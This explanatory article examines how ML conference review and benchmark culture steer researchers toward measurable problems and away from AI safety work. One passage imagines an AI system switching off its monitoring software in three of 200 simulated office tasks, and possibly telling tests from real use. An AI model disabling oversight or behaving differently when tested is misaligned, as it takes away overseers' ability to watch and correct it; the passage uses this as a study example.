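# How publication and review incentives steer machine learning researchers toward benchmarked problems, and whether they kept academics out of AI safety

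## What is a benchmarked problem, and how does machine learning decide what to publish?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs use examples, rather than rules written by a programmer, to learn tasks such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. Researchers usually report progress as a score on a shared test, and a handful of very large conferences decide which reports to publish. Many researchers believe that these two practices together draw papers and students to problems that have an accepted test and tend to delay work on those that don't.

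AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. Few academics worked on it before about 2021. A common explanation is that researchers couldn't measure progress on its problems, so they couldn't build careers on them.

### Reading a results table

A benchmark is a shared task with fixed data and a fixed scoring rule, so that researchers can compare different methods. Suppose the task is to name the object in a photograph, and the makers of the benchmark have labelled 60,000 photographs by hand. Researchers train their programs on 50,000 of these and use the other 10,000, called the test set, only for scoring. A program can memorise its training photographs, so a high score on those would be weak evidence that it can label new ones. The scoring rule is called the metric. Here it is accuracy, the percentage of test photographs that the program labels correctly.

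A team with a new method might then publish a table like this one, in which every name and number is invented:

| Method | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| Method A | 91.3% |
| Method B | 93.0% |
| Method C | 94.1% |
| New method | 94.6% |

Methods A, B and C are baselines, which are existing methods whose scores the team compares with its own. Method C had the best published score on the benchmark, called the state of the art (SOTA), until the new method in this paper beat it. A reader who knows the benchmark can see this in about five seconds, without understanding anything about how the new method works.

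A reader can't judge everything about the new record in five seconds. The half-point improvement amounts to 50 of the 10,000 test photographs. If the two methods made their errors independently, chance variation in which photographs were chosen would give the difference a standard error of about 0.33 points, so the improvement is only one and a half standard errors. (Both methods were tested on the same photographs, which usually makes the comparison more precise, but the table doesn't show by how much.) The table also doesn't show whether the team tried forty settings of its own method and two of Method C's, or how much compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model, each method used. Still, another team can rerun the comparison and get a number, which researchers in many fields can't do.

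A research problem is benchmarked if researchers can report progress on it as a score on a benchmark the field accepts. A problem with no accepted benchmark is unmeasured, however important it may be. Acceptance matters as much as the score, because a score of 94.6% means very little without baselines to compare it with. Anyone can quickly invent a test, but it has no baselines until other teams use it.

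### From submission to decision

In machine learning, conference papers count for more than journal articles, whereas in most sciences a conference talk is a preliminary to the journal article. The main general venues are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All three put full papers through peer review, the judgement of other researchers before publication. Researchers use conferences partly for speed, since a conference promises a decision by a fixed date a few months off. Even so, authors commonly post a preprint, an unreviewed public copy, before any reviewer has reported. Journals accept papers all year round but have lower standing. In October, NeurIPS (2026) announced that 88 papers already accepted by three journals would also get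 a place at the December conference, to make them more visible.

At ICLR, for example, authors in the current round had to submit their papers by 25 September 2026, according to the call for papers. Review is double blind, which means reviewers do not see the authors' names and authors never learn the reviewers'. The main text can be up to nine pages long. Authors can add an appendix of any length, but ICLR's guidelines do not require reviewers to read it. The organisers reject some papers without review for breaking the rules, which is called desk rejection. The rest go to about three or four reviewers, who each write a report and give a score. These reports were scheduled to appear online, unsigned, on 5 November, after which authors had two weeks to reply and revise. Reviewers then confer in private with an area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, and decisions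 are due on 16 December.

The reviewers are mostly other authors, and many are young. For 2026, ICML asked that reviewers have at least as much experience as a second-year graduate student and two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. Each reviewer could expect five or six submissions. ICLR now requires anyone with three or more papers in the round to review at least six.

Rejection is seldom the end of a paper, because its authors can submit it elsewhere, revised or not, as long as only one venue has it at a time. The conference calendar makes this easy. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set 24 September for decisions, one day before ICLR's submission deadline. Authors whom ICLR rejects in December can submit to ICML by 22 January, the date given in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues. NeurIPS took its 2026 submissions in early May. An author can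 therefore make about three attempts a year, usually with new reviewers each time. If a reviewer objects that the new method loses to Method C, the author can improve it before the next deadline, but the author can do much less if a reviewer doubts that the problem matters.

### The amount of reading

The best account of the present scale of peer review is the retrospective that ICLR (2026) published in March. The conference received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, close to four for each submission. It accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of the valid submissions. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, many presumably after reading unfavorable reviews. Among the 13,763 papers that stayed in until a decision, the acceptance rate was 39%.

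The other two conferences are about as large and slightly more selective. ICML (2026) lists 24,661 submissions and 6,552 acceptances, about 26.6%. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives the most recent full figures for NeurIPS, with 21,575 submissions to the main track and an acceptance rate of 24.5%.

Submissions are growing faster than the number of reviewers. ICLR received 11,603 submissions in 2025 and 19,525 in 2026, an increase of 68%, while the number of reviewers rose by 18% (ICLR, 2026). The current round may be far larger. Hiemstra (2026), a researcher posting on Mastodon, put it at 60,000 submissions and shared a screenshot of another post claiming that the round drew more submissions than all the rounds from 2013 to 2026 combined. Neither claim is official, but 60,000 would be around three times the previous year's total. ICLR now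 limits each author to 20 papers, and limits teams in which nobody has yet published at a major venue to one paper per author.

Some reviewers save time by using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, even when the organisers forbid it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026 in which some reviewers could use these models for limited help and others could not use them at all. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using one anyway. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered, so the true share could be rather different. The policy made almost no difference to scores or to which papers were accepted.

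### What a reviewer has to judge

When the chairs of ICLR 2027 explained their new limits, they wrote that reviewing helps the community find work worth its attention and helps institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and compute, because a paper's real impact may take years to show. Reviewers judge a paper on correctness and significance. Correctness is whether the main claims come with convincing evidence. The chairs call this mostly objective, though it can take an enormous amount of work to verify. Significance is whether the finding is new, unexpected and important. The chairs call this "entirely subjective", a matter of a community's shared taste in problems.

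A benchmark score gives a hurried reviewer evidence that the method works, and a new record can replace the reviewer's own opinion about whether the work matters. Such a shortcut, used in place of a full judgement, is called a reviewer heuristic. How often reviewers rely on this one is disputed.

In theory, heavy workloads and shortcuts can feed each other. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, built a small mathematical model of the process. Authors in the model choose between acceptance-oriented work, which they plan around what reviewers are likely to reward, and exploratory work, whose reception is harder to predict. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and "proxy" assessment, which relies on inexpensive signals of merit. Let *y* be the share of reviews done by proxy. The author's gain from choosing acceptance-oriented over exploratory work is

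*D*<sub>author</sub> = α + β*y*

Here α is the gain when every review is careful: the research cost the author saves, plus the value of any difference in the chance of acceptance. The term β measures how much the gain grows as proxy reviewing spreads. Reviewers face a matching sum. If *x* is the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work, a reviewer's gain from judging by proxy is

*D*<sub>reviewer</sub> = γ + κ*x*

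with κ positive when acceptance-oriented work adds to the reviewing load.

Now suppose α and γ are negative, so that authors do better by exploring when all reviewing is careful, and reviewers do better by reviewing carefully when all authors explore. Suppose also that β and κ are large enough to make α + β and γ + κ positive. Each side then has a tipping point, at *y* = −α/β for authors and *x* = −γ/κ for reviewers. If α = −1 and β = 4, acceptance-oriented work becomes the better choice once more than a quarter of reviews are by proxy. If both shares start below their tipping points, they shrink towards zero, and if both start above, they grow until all authors do acceptance-oriented work and all reviews are by proxy. The same rules can sustain either outcome, and a single author or reviewer who changes course in the bad one mostly just ends up worse off.

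The model shows that such a trap is possible, but not that machine learning is in one, because Liu and colleagues chose illustrative values instead of estimating them from a conference. They also worry mainly about papers that AI systems produce with little effort, rather than about benchmarks, and a benchmark score is only one of the low-effort signals a reviewer might use.

### Two projects

A doctoral student might try to raise accuracy on the photograph test, or might study whether an AI system would pursue goals that its designers did not intend. The second project belongs to alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue what their designers or users intend.

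A reviewer of the photograph paper can check whether the authors used the standard test set and kept it out of training, whether the baselines include the strongest recent method, and whether that method's score matches the one its inventors published. The reviewer can also ask for an ablation, in which the authors remove one component of the method and score it again to see where the gain comes from. If the authors supply code, the reviewer can run it. Most of these checks have definite answers. The size of the gain is also a rough measure of significance, though it may be a poor one, since half a point on a test that researchers have tired of may not matter.

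The paper on unintended goals is harder to review. Suppose it reports that a system was given 200 simulated office tasks, each with an opportunity to switch off the software that monitors it, and that the system did so in three. A reviewer can check the count, but the count doesn't show whether the system has a goal or was confused by the instructions. A count of zero would also be ambiguous, because the system might be safe or might only be able to distinguish a test from real use. There is no Method C to compare with, and no agreement on what a good number would be. The paper might instead offer a mathematical argument about idealised agents. The reviewer could then follow each step of the proof and still not know whether real systems resemble the ideal ones. Either way, the verdict on significance depends heavily on whether the reviewer already thinks the danger is real.

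The rules still allow the second project. ICLR's call for papers lists safety among its topics, alongside learning theory, where a paper can rest on a proof and report no benchmark score. NeurIPS invites in-depth analysis of the limitations of existing methods. Any pull towards the first project comes from how people apply the rules and how authors expect them to be applied. The difference between the projects may not last, because an unmeasured problem becomes a benchmarked one when somebody builds a test that the field accepts.

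How strongly do publication and review incentives pull researchers towards benchmarked problems, and does that pull explain who worked on AI safety? A strong pull would not settle the second question. An academic in 2015 might never have heard of alignment, or might have heard of it and thought it was science fiction, and a good benchmark might not have changed much in either case.

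## Do reviewers really demand state-of-the-art results?

Many researchers complain that reviewers reject papers for failing to beat the best published score. This may happen, but the complaints may be a poor guide to how often, since authors tend to remember unfair objections and forget fair ones. Reviewing guidelines only describe what organisers want. The best evidence of what reviewers do is the text of their reviews, where they seem to ask for more experiments more often than for state-of-the-art results.

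### Why a reviewer might use the score

In *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, Rogers and Augenstein (2020) tried to explain why well-meaning people would review badly. Natural language processing (NLP) is a field that builds programs to handle human language, and it relies heavily on machine learning. They argue that nobody can reliably pick out the best quarter or so of submissions, as conferences ask reviewers to do. If a few papers are outstanding and merit then tails off slowly, as citation counts suggest, the worst accepted paper and the best rejected one differ in merit by less than 1%. The two papers may also have different faults, such as an incomplete evaluation in one and a very narrow use in the other, and no rule settles which is worse.

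Extra reviewers don't necessarily help. At SIGCOMM 2006, a computer networking conference, the organisers settled the easy cases first and then assigned up to nine more reviewers to each paper on which opinion was split. The people who had to compare these papers were reportedly "nearly driven insane".

Reviewers are unpaid and short of time, so they often ask questions that are easier to answer than whether the research is good, such as whether the English is fluent, the laboratory is famous, the method looks complicated enough, or the results beat the state of the art. Rogers and Augenstein accept that a paper offering a new method should show that the method is better than earlier ones. But they object to treating accuracy as the only way to be better, because a method might instead need less compute or data, or be easier to interpret.

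They also think reviewers are biased against new ideas, and this matters more for problems without benchmarks. A paper is easier to judge when it has clear predecessors and a table of scores. When it has neither, reviewers are more likely to rely on another shortcut, such as whether the topic is fashionable.

Reviewers may also ask "are there any obvious ways to improve this paper?" instead of "how good is this paper?" Rogers and Augenstein suspect this partly because short papers, which have less room for experiments, are accepted less often. At EMNLP 2020, a large NLP conference, the acceptance rate was 24.6% for long papers and 16.7% for short ones, and two other conferences that year had gaps of about eight points. But short papers may also be weaker on average, which could explain the gap.

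Poor matching of papers to reviewers probably makes all this worse. Authors who can't count on a reviewer from their own subfield need an argument that persuades outsiders, such as beating the best score. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main NLP conferences, assigns papers by a partly automatic process. It warns reviewers that they will sometimes get papers a little outside their subfield, and that qualified reviewers are hardest to find for very novel or unusual work. That work is therefore the most likely to go to reviewers from outside its subfield.

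Some critics look beyond reviewers and partly blame a loss of leadership for "SOTA-chasing", their term for pursuing record scores that teach the field little of lasting value. In their account, a fairly small group of senior researchers and funders used to set long-term goals and choose tests to serve them. Now, they say, the agenda depends on which datasets and models people download, and newcomers who need a paper at the next conference far outnumber people who worry about the next twenty years.

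These arguments all come from the experience of people who know the system well but didn't count anything. *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one figure, from the organisers of the 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They found after the conference that shortcuts of this kind made up 24.3% of the problems authors reported with their reviews. The figure is a share of complaints, not of reviews, and it covers every shortcut on the organisers' list, not only the one about records.

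### What the rules allow

In NLP, the reviewing rules are now clearly against demanding state-of-the-art results. In its list of common reviewer mistakes, ACL Rolling Review says such results are "neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution", and reviewers shouldn't count their absence against a paper if the authors don't claim them. It also warns reviewers against marking a paper down because its results are negative, its method is simple, its topic is narrow or its idea has no precedent.

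Under the guidelines, reviewers can still ask for comparisons. A reviewer who thinks recent baselines are missing should name them. Reviewers should list an extra experiment as a suggestion unless the paper's claim depends on it. They should ask for a comparison with a closed commercial model only if it bears directly on the claim, partly because outsiders can't tell whether such a model was trained on the test questions. They should also check that the baselines were tuned well enough for a fair comparison. Since October 2024, authors have been able to report a review that breaks the guidelines to the area chair.

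These rules cover NLP conferences, not NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, and reviewers may not follow them. The organisers probably wrote them because reviewers were often demanding state-of-the-art results.

### What reviewers write

Purkayastha and colleagues looked for these shortcuts in 684 reviews of 476 NLP papers, all from 2022. They used GPT-4, a large language model, to pick out 1,776 passages that might be shortcuts from the reviews' lists of weaknesses. Two doctoral students with reviewing experience then labelled 500 of these passages, marking which shortcut each one used or that it wasn't a shortcut, and a more senior researcher settled disagreements.

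The labelling was hard even for people who knew the field. The students' agreement began at 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.52 after the team expanded its instructions and added worked examples. Two other readers, who hadn't helped write the instructions, reached 0.48.

The most common shortcut was asking for extra experiments without a good reason, followed by complaints about novelty and about language errors. "Does not beat the state of the art" was one of the available labels, but it wasn't among the three most common.

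Purkayastha and colleagues then trained a smaller language model to label the remaining 1,276 passages. Requests for extra experiments were still the most common, but the objection that results didn't set a record was more common than in the students' labels. The model's labels deserve less weight than the students' because, under strict scoring, it chose the right label for only 46% to 59% of the passages in three test rounds. However, when one of the human annotators checked 100 of its new labels, the agreement was 0.56, about as good as the agreement between the students.

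This evidence doesn't show what share of all reviews contain the objection. The passages were only those that GPT-4 had flagged as suspicious, and in a check of 100 of them, about a quarter were not shortcuts. Allowing for that, the 684 reviews contained an average of nearly two shortcuts each. Reviewers wrote these reviews after the organisers added the list of shortcuts to the reviewing guidelines in 2021, so the warning clearly hadn't ended the habit.

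ICLR is closer to the centre of machine learning, and it publishes the reviews of both rejected and accepted papers. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2025) used a language model to sort the strengths and weaknesses that reviewers listed for a sample of 4,000 papers from the 2024 and 2025 rounds. Reviewers' most common criticisms of the experiments were weak or missing baselines, too few datasets or too narrow a domain, missing ablations, and results that would be hard to reproduce.

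They also modeled how closely each kind of comment was linked to the reviewer's score, with a larger coefficient meaning a closer link. Criticism of a paper's novelty had the largest coefficient, at 0.47, followed by criticism of its experiments, at 0.32. Praise for results, which includes praise for large gains, had a coefficient of 0.19. Criticism of results, which includes complaints that gains are marginal, was not among the eleven strongest predictors. These findings count against the view that ICLR reviewers mainly reward larger gains.

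This evidence isn't decisive, though. The model predicted scores only moderately well, reaching 0.49 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and predictions from comment length alone reached 0.43. The causation could also run the other way. A reviewer who has already decided against a paper may call it unoriginal because authors find that charge hard to refute.

The longest record comes from Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, who used a language model to extract each separate criticism from about 299,000 ICLR reviews written for the 2020 to 2027 conferences. The mix of criticisms changed a good deal:

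| Kind of criticism | Share in 2020–2022 | Share in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the writing | 24% | 10% |
| Scope of the experiments | 13% | 18% |
| Statistical rigour | 2% | 7% |
| Typing and formatting errors | 6% | 1% |

Reviews contained about seven criticisms each throughout. Requests for broader experiments, such as tests on more datasets or larger models, therefore rose modestly, from about one per review to about 1.3. Missing baselines were counted separately. Complaints about clarity changed more, falling from about 1.7 per review to about 0.7.

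Language models may account for some of this, because authors use them to tidy their prose and reviewers use them to write reviews. One detector flagged 62.7% of the 2027 reviews as written or edited by a language model, against almost none in 2020 to 2022, although a second detector flagged only 16.8% of them. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared human reviews with reviews by three language models and found that weak comparison with baselines was a particularly common complaint in the models' reviews, while human reviewers put more weight on the cost of computation. If the same holds at ICLR, part of the growing demand for experiments comes from language models, and researchers' own standards may have changed less than the table suggests.

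### Asking for evidence and asking for a win

A reviewer of the photograph paper might object that the new method loses to Method C, that the paper doesn't compare the two, or that the new method should also be tested on a second collection of photographs. Only the first objection is a demand for state-of-the-art results. The other two are often fair requests, and an author can meet them by adding a few rows to the table, even if the new method comes second in some of those rows.

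But these objections all assume that there are other methods and datasets to compare with. The study of 200 simulated office tasks has no Method C to add. A reviewer can still ask for one, out of habit or because the request is fair for most papers, and the author can only explain why it doesn't exist. Reasonable requests for evidence may therefore favour benchmarked problems more than demands for state-of-the-art results do. This is an inference from which requests are common, because none of these counts separates papers on benchmarked problems from the rest.

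The counts could also understate the demand for state-of-the-art results. If authors expect reviewers to reject a paper that falls short of the best score, they will keep tuning the method until it reaches that score or drop the project before submitting, so reviewers will seldom need to raise the objection. Measuring the demand properly would require randomly assigning reviewers versions of the same paper with different results tables and comparing their ratings.

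### How much is chance

If reviewers applied a firm rule about scores, they should agree fairly often, since anyone can check which number is higher. In 2014 NeurIPS (then called NIPS) tested agreement by sending a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Rogers and Augenstein write that the committees disagreed on 57% of the papers, but that figure is probably the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected. If each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, they could have disagreed on at most half.

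On that reading, the committees disagreed on somewhat over a quarter of all papers. If the second committee had picked its quarter by lottery, it would have rejected about 75% of the first committee's choices, so a 57% rejection rate is better than a lottery, but not by a wide margin. One NLP paper, for example, was rejected from one conference with a score of 2.3 out of 5, then won an award at another.

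Reviewers also notice different faults. Gusev found that in the 2020 to 2025 ICLR rounds, when two reviewers criticized the same paper, only about a tenth of the criticisms on the shorter list also appeared on the other. The overlap was 12.0% in 2026 and 21.3% in 2027. Some of that rise is associated with reviews that the detector flagged, but overlap also rose between unflagged reviews. Greater overlap makes reviewers easier to predict, but it doesn't necessarily make them better judges.

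So a rule requiring state-of-the-art results can't decide most cases near the cutoff, unless nearly every submission already meets it. Noise in reviewing might still push authors towards benchmarked problems, because reviewers may disagree less about a paper with a benchmark score that anyone can check. This too is an inference, and it holds only for some authors.

Suppose a conference accepts papers with an average score above 6. One author has a paper that deserves 6.5, and another has a paper that deserves 5.5. Suppose also that the average score varies around the deserved one along a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5 if the result is easy to check and 1.5 if it depends on the reviewers' taste. These numbers are invented, but they give the following chances of acceptance:

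| Score the paper deserves | Result easy to check | Result depends on taste |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 84% | 63% |
| 5.5 | 16% | 37% |

Noisy reviewing hurts the better paper and helps the weaker one, so on its own it would push strong work towards benchmarks, where results are easily checked, and weak work away from them. But researchers can also see a benchmark score before submission, so they can keep improving a method that falls short. When a paper depends on the reviewers' taste, they learn much less in advance about which row of the table applies.

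Resubmission weakens the effect. If the better paper is submitted three times, with new, independent reviewers each time, its chance of at least one acceptance is over 99% if its result is easy to check and 95% if it is not. The weaker paper's chances rise to 40% and 75%, respectively. For good work, then, noise in reviewing mostly causes delay, which matters little to an author who can wait a year but a great deal to one who needs the paper by a fixed date.

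## What does the published record show about the pull of shared datasets?

Machine learning researchers test most of their work on a few popular datasets, and they came to rely on them somewhat more between 2015 and 2020. One would expect this if careers depended on benchmark scores, but researchers also have other good reasons to use the same data as everyone else, and readers can seldom tell from a published paper which reason applied.

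### Counting datasets

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) draws on Papers With Code, an online catalogue of papers, datasets and benchmark scores that researchers at Facebook created and anyone could add to. The main analysis covers 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition. These papers used 2,063 datasets a total of 49,008 times, since many used more than one.

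For each task, Koch and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Here it is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often, and it approaches 1 as they come to use only one. If *x*<sub>i</sub> is the number of times researchers used dataset *i*, *n* is the number of datasets and *x̄* is the average number of uses, then

*G* = Σ<sub>i</sub>Σ<sub>j</sub> |*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>j</sub>| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

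Suppose researchers working on a task used one dataset 70 times and three others 10 times each. The numerator adds up the differences in use across 16 pairs, because it counts each pair in both orders and also pairs each dataset with itself. Six of those pairs differ by 60 and the rest don't differ, so the sum is 360. The average number of uses is 25, so the denominator is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800, and *G* is 360/800 = 0.45. The formula gives values that are too low when there are few datasets, so Koch and colleagues multiply by *n*/(*n* − 1), here 4/3, which raises the result to 0.60.

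That was also the median for real tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the example, a rise that large would take the leading dataset from about 62 of the 100 uses to 70. Concentration was high, but it grew only modestly, and it grew less in natural language processing, where even the direction of the change depended on how they set up the model.

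Researchers had alternatives to borrowing datasets from other tasks. In more than half of the tasks, at least 62.5% of the distinct datasets in use were made for that task. Yet in more than half of the tasks, papers used borrowed datasets at least 57.8% of the time. Borrowing was much more common in computer vision than in language research. In image generation, an extreme case, only about 7% of papers tested their methods on data designed for that task.

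In a related sample of 43,140 dataset uses, more than half were of datasets from twelve institutions, mostly Western universities and companies. Koch and colleagues suspect that this gives those institutions a lot of influence over which questions researchers ask, but they leave that for others to test.

### Why everyone might use the same dataset

If a student tests a new method on the most popular photograph dataset, the catalogue entry doesn't show why the student chose it. Reviewers may expect it. The dataset is also free, and other people have already written the software to load it. Other methods have published scores on it, so it may offer the fairest comparison. Or the student may think that recognising objects is an important problem and that these photographs represent it well.

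Koch and colleagues accept some of these explanations. They write that a community has to concentrate on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good, and that only a few institutions can get some kinds of data, such as medical records or the logs of self-driving cars. The borrowing figures narrow the possibilities slightly, because researchers who chose datasets only for how well they represented the problem probably wouldn't test image generation mostly on data made for something else. Convenience, fair comparison and career pressure could all still explain the borrowing.

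The count also leaves out most work on unmeasured problems. A paper that proves a theorem or describes a new danger may use no dataset and so be missing from the sample. The Gini coefficient therefore measures only how researchers divide their attention among benchmarks, and it could rise in every task even while more researchers stopped using benchmarks.

AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) reports that the paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS. The paper proposed no new method and beat no record, but it won in a recently introduced track for work on datasets and benchmarks, so the award is little evidence of how reviewers in the main track would have treated it.

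### What influential papers appeal to

Authors also have to explain why their work is worth reading. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied these explanations in 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line. They marked every quality that a sentence presented as desirable, starting from a list of ethical principles and adding new qualities as they found them. They also graded how well each paper connected its project to a social need and noted whether it discussed possible harm.

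| What the paper did | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Appealed to performance | 96% |
| Appealed to generalization, meaning success on new data or tasks | 89% |
| Appealed to novelty | 77% |
| Mentioned a need of society | 32% |
| Argued, at least in part, that the project would serve that need | 15% |
| Mentioned possible harm | 2% |

Two people independently read 40% of the papers. They agreed only moderately on which qualities a paper praised (0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement), but more closely on social need (0.60) and harm (0.79). Labelling errors could hardly explain differences as large as those in the table.

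These authors were writing for reviewers, so the table is fairly good evidence of what they thought reviewers wanted. It is weaker evidence about benchmarks, because "performance" includes any claim that a method works better, whether or not it sets a record, and almost any paper offering a method would make such a claim. Birhane and colleagues also chose heavily cited papers in order to study the ones that shape the field. Researchers may cite a paper mainly because its method works well, in which case less cited papers would appeal to performance less often.

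There is also no comparison with another science, and pure chemistry papers might rarely mention social needs either. The lack of discussion of harm is more striking, because some of the papers were about identifying people in images or swapping faces in video. The researchers may have thought reviewers wouldn't reward a discussion of harm, or they may never have considered it, and a benchmark for harm wouldn't necessarily have changed that.

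### How scores came to settle arguments

Machine learning didn't always work this way. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, reconstructed the change from archives, 45 interviews and a count of about 90,000 papers. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US military's research agency, DARPA, gave large grants to a few leading AI researchers and asked for little in return. The researchers disagreed about what intelligence was and had no agreed way to settle this. DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and according to one history of the period, they watched researchers for signs of nervousness as they spoke.

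AI research lost much of its funding after it failed to deliver what its leaders had promised. In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest in speech recognition. Teams would use their programs to transcribe recordings not used in development, the team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. A team at Carnegie Mellon University had written rules for interpreting speech, while the company BBN used a statistical model that learned from examples. BBN won narrowly, to general surprise. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical model won easily.

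Such contests spread to other kinds of AI, and companies began to sponsor them. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) partly credits the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations, with making benchmark scores a competitive goal among researchers.

Koch and Peterson argue that this system narrowed the field to one approach, deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet won a contest on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. Koch and Peterson counted papers from 14 leading venues and found that work on deep learning grew very rapidly from 2013, while work on the other main approaches stayed about level and so shrank as a share of the field. They write that when people equate a contribution's importance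 with a record score, the safest career choice is to make a small change to the current best method.

Researchers had, however, been competing on benchmarks for 25 years before AlexNet, and several approaches went in and out of fashion during that time. Koch and Peterson explain that these approaches were about equally accurate on the computers of the day, and that reviewers and theorists also valued other merits, such as learning from few examples. Benchmarks seem to have narrowed the field only once faster chips and larger datasets gave one approach a big lead. Researchers might have switched to that approach even if they had no careers to protect.

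Koch and Peterson also write that record scores became necessary for acceptance at the major conferences, but the text of ICLR's reviews doesn't support a claim that strong. They also count methods rather than problems, and a researcher who takes up deep learning can still choose almost any problem. Method and problem are still connected, because deep networks are hard to explain and need a great deal of data, and a researcher who works on either weakness may get no credit in a table of accuracy scores.

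### What shared tests do well

The same history contains a good argument for benchmarks, which is that researchers with unfashionable ideas could succeed by winning a contest. Under the old system, they had to persuade a small circle of people who mostly knew one another. One of the people who built BBN's model said linguists had dismissed that kind of model as "dumb engineering", and neural networks were out of favour for years before AlexNet.

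Benchmarks also lower the cost of taking part in research. As Koch, Denton and colleagues point out, a rich institution can pay once to collect and label the data, and anyone else can then use it. Other researchers can test a claim on the same data without trusting the author or sharing the author's theory.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks and then asks why they worked anyway. Its main explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, although scores don't. Models that do better on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, mostly also do better on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a set of messy web images designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era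 models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order.

If this holds for the photograph test, the new method's 94.6% is a poor guide to its accuracy on other photographs, but a method with a clear lead will probably keep its lead. That is a strong reason to use benchmarks to compare methods on a given problem, though it doesn't help anyone decide whether the problem was worth choosing.

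The defence is also weaker for language models. Their makers train them on huge amounts of web text, which may include the test questions or others like them, so a worse model can win because it has had more practice. The essay proposes giving every model the same practice before testing. Many newer benchmarks also combine scores from a wide range of tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model can change the order of the strongest ones.

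AI has progressed very fast since benchmarks took over, and Koch and Peterson, though critical of benchmarks, give them much of the credit. Computing power and datasets also grew enormously over the same period, so it is hard to say how much credit benchmarks deserve. Some recent critics make narrower complaints. In an ICML paper, Iranmanesh (2026) asks what the field loses by concentrating its evaluation, without calling benchmarking a mistake.

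### The recent critics

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's research centre, reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the faults of benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. It sorts the faults into nine groups, including poor documentation, commercial influence and gaming. The researchers started from well-cited critiques, followed the citations, and generally left out papers that proposed new benchmarks. The review is therefore a good catalogue of objections, but it can't show how common each fault is.

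Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays was actually detecting the tubes doctors insert to treat them. When they removed the images with tubes, its performance fell by more than 20%. Reuel and colleagues examined 24 leading benchmarks for language models and found that only four came with scripts for reproducing the results, which weakens the claim that anyone can check a score.

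The case most relevant to how researchers choose problems comes from medicine. Blagec and colleagues compared the tasks that clinicians said they wanted AI to do with the existing benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks didn't meet the clinicians' needs, and the tasks clinicians wanted most urgently had no benchmark. Researchers may have neglected those tasks because they had no benchmark. Patient records may also have been too hard to obtain, which would have held back both the benchmarks and the research.

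*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats the power that benchmarks give their makers as a case of what the political philosopher Iris Marion Young called structural injustice, which is harm that arises from many people's ordinary and defensible choices. A researcher reasonably works on the benchmark that others recognise, and a reviewer reasonably asks for it. Together they strengthen the position of whoever made the benchmark, which is increasingly a well-funded laboratory. Among the papers that Birhane and colleagues read, the share with an author from a company also rose, from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% a decade later.

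Branford and Kraft argue that few people can get others to adopt a benchmark, though anyone can publish one. For example, researchers who work on languages with little digital text have built benchmarks for them, but these get little attention from anyone else. If Branford and Kraft are right, building a benchmark for a neglected problem may do little to draw people to it unless the wider field comes to care about the score.

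They add that refusing to compete on the accepted benchmarks is likely to hurt a researcher's career. This is plausible, but they don't measure the harm. Measuring it would mean following the careers of researchers who refused and comparing them with those of equally able colleagues who didn't.

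## Why would a student with a deadline choose the benchmarked problem?

Ignoring the accepted benchmarks is riskier for a doctoral student than for a professor, because the student has to finish a degree. If a problem without a benchmark takes longer to work on, a student may avoid it even if they think it is more important. The strength of this pressure depends on how many papers students need and what happens to those who fall short, and much of the evidence on this is anecdotal.

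### What students need, and by when

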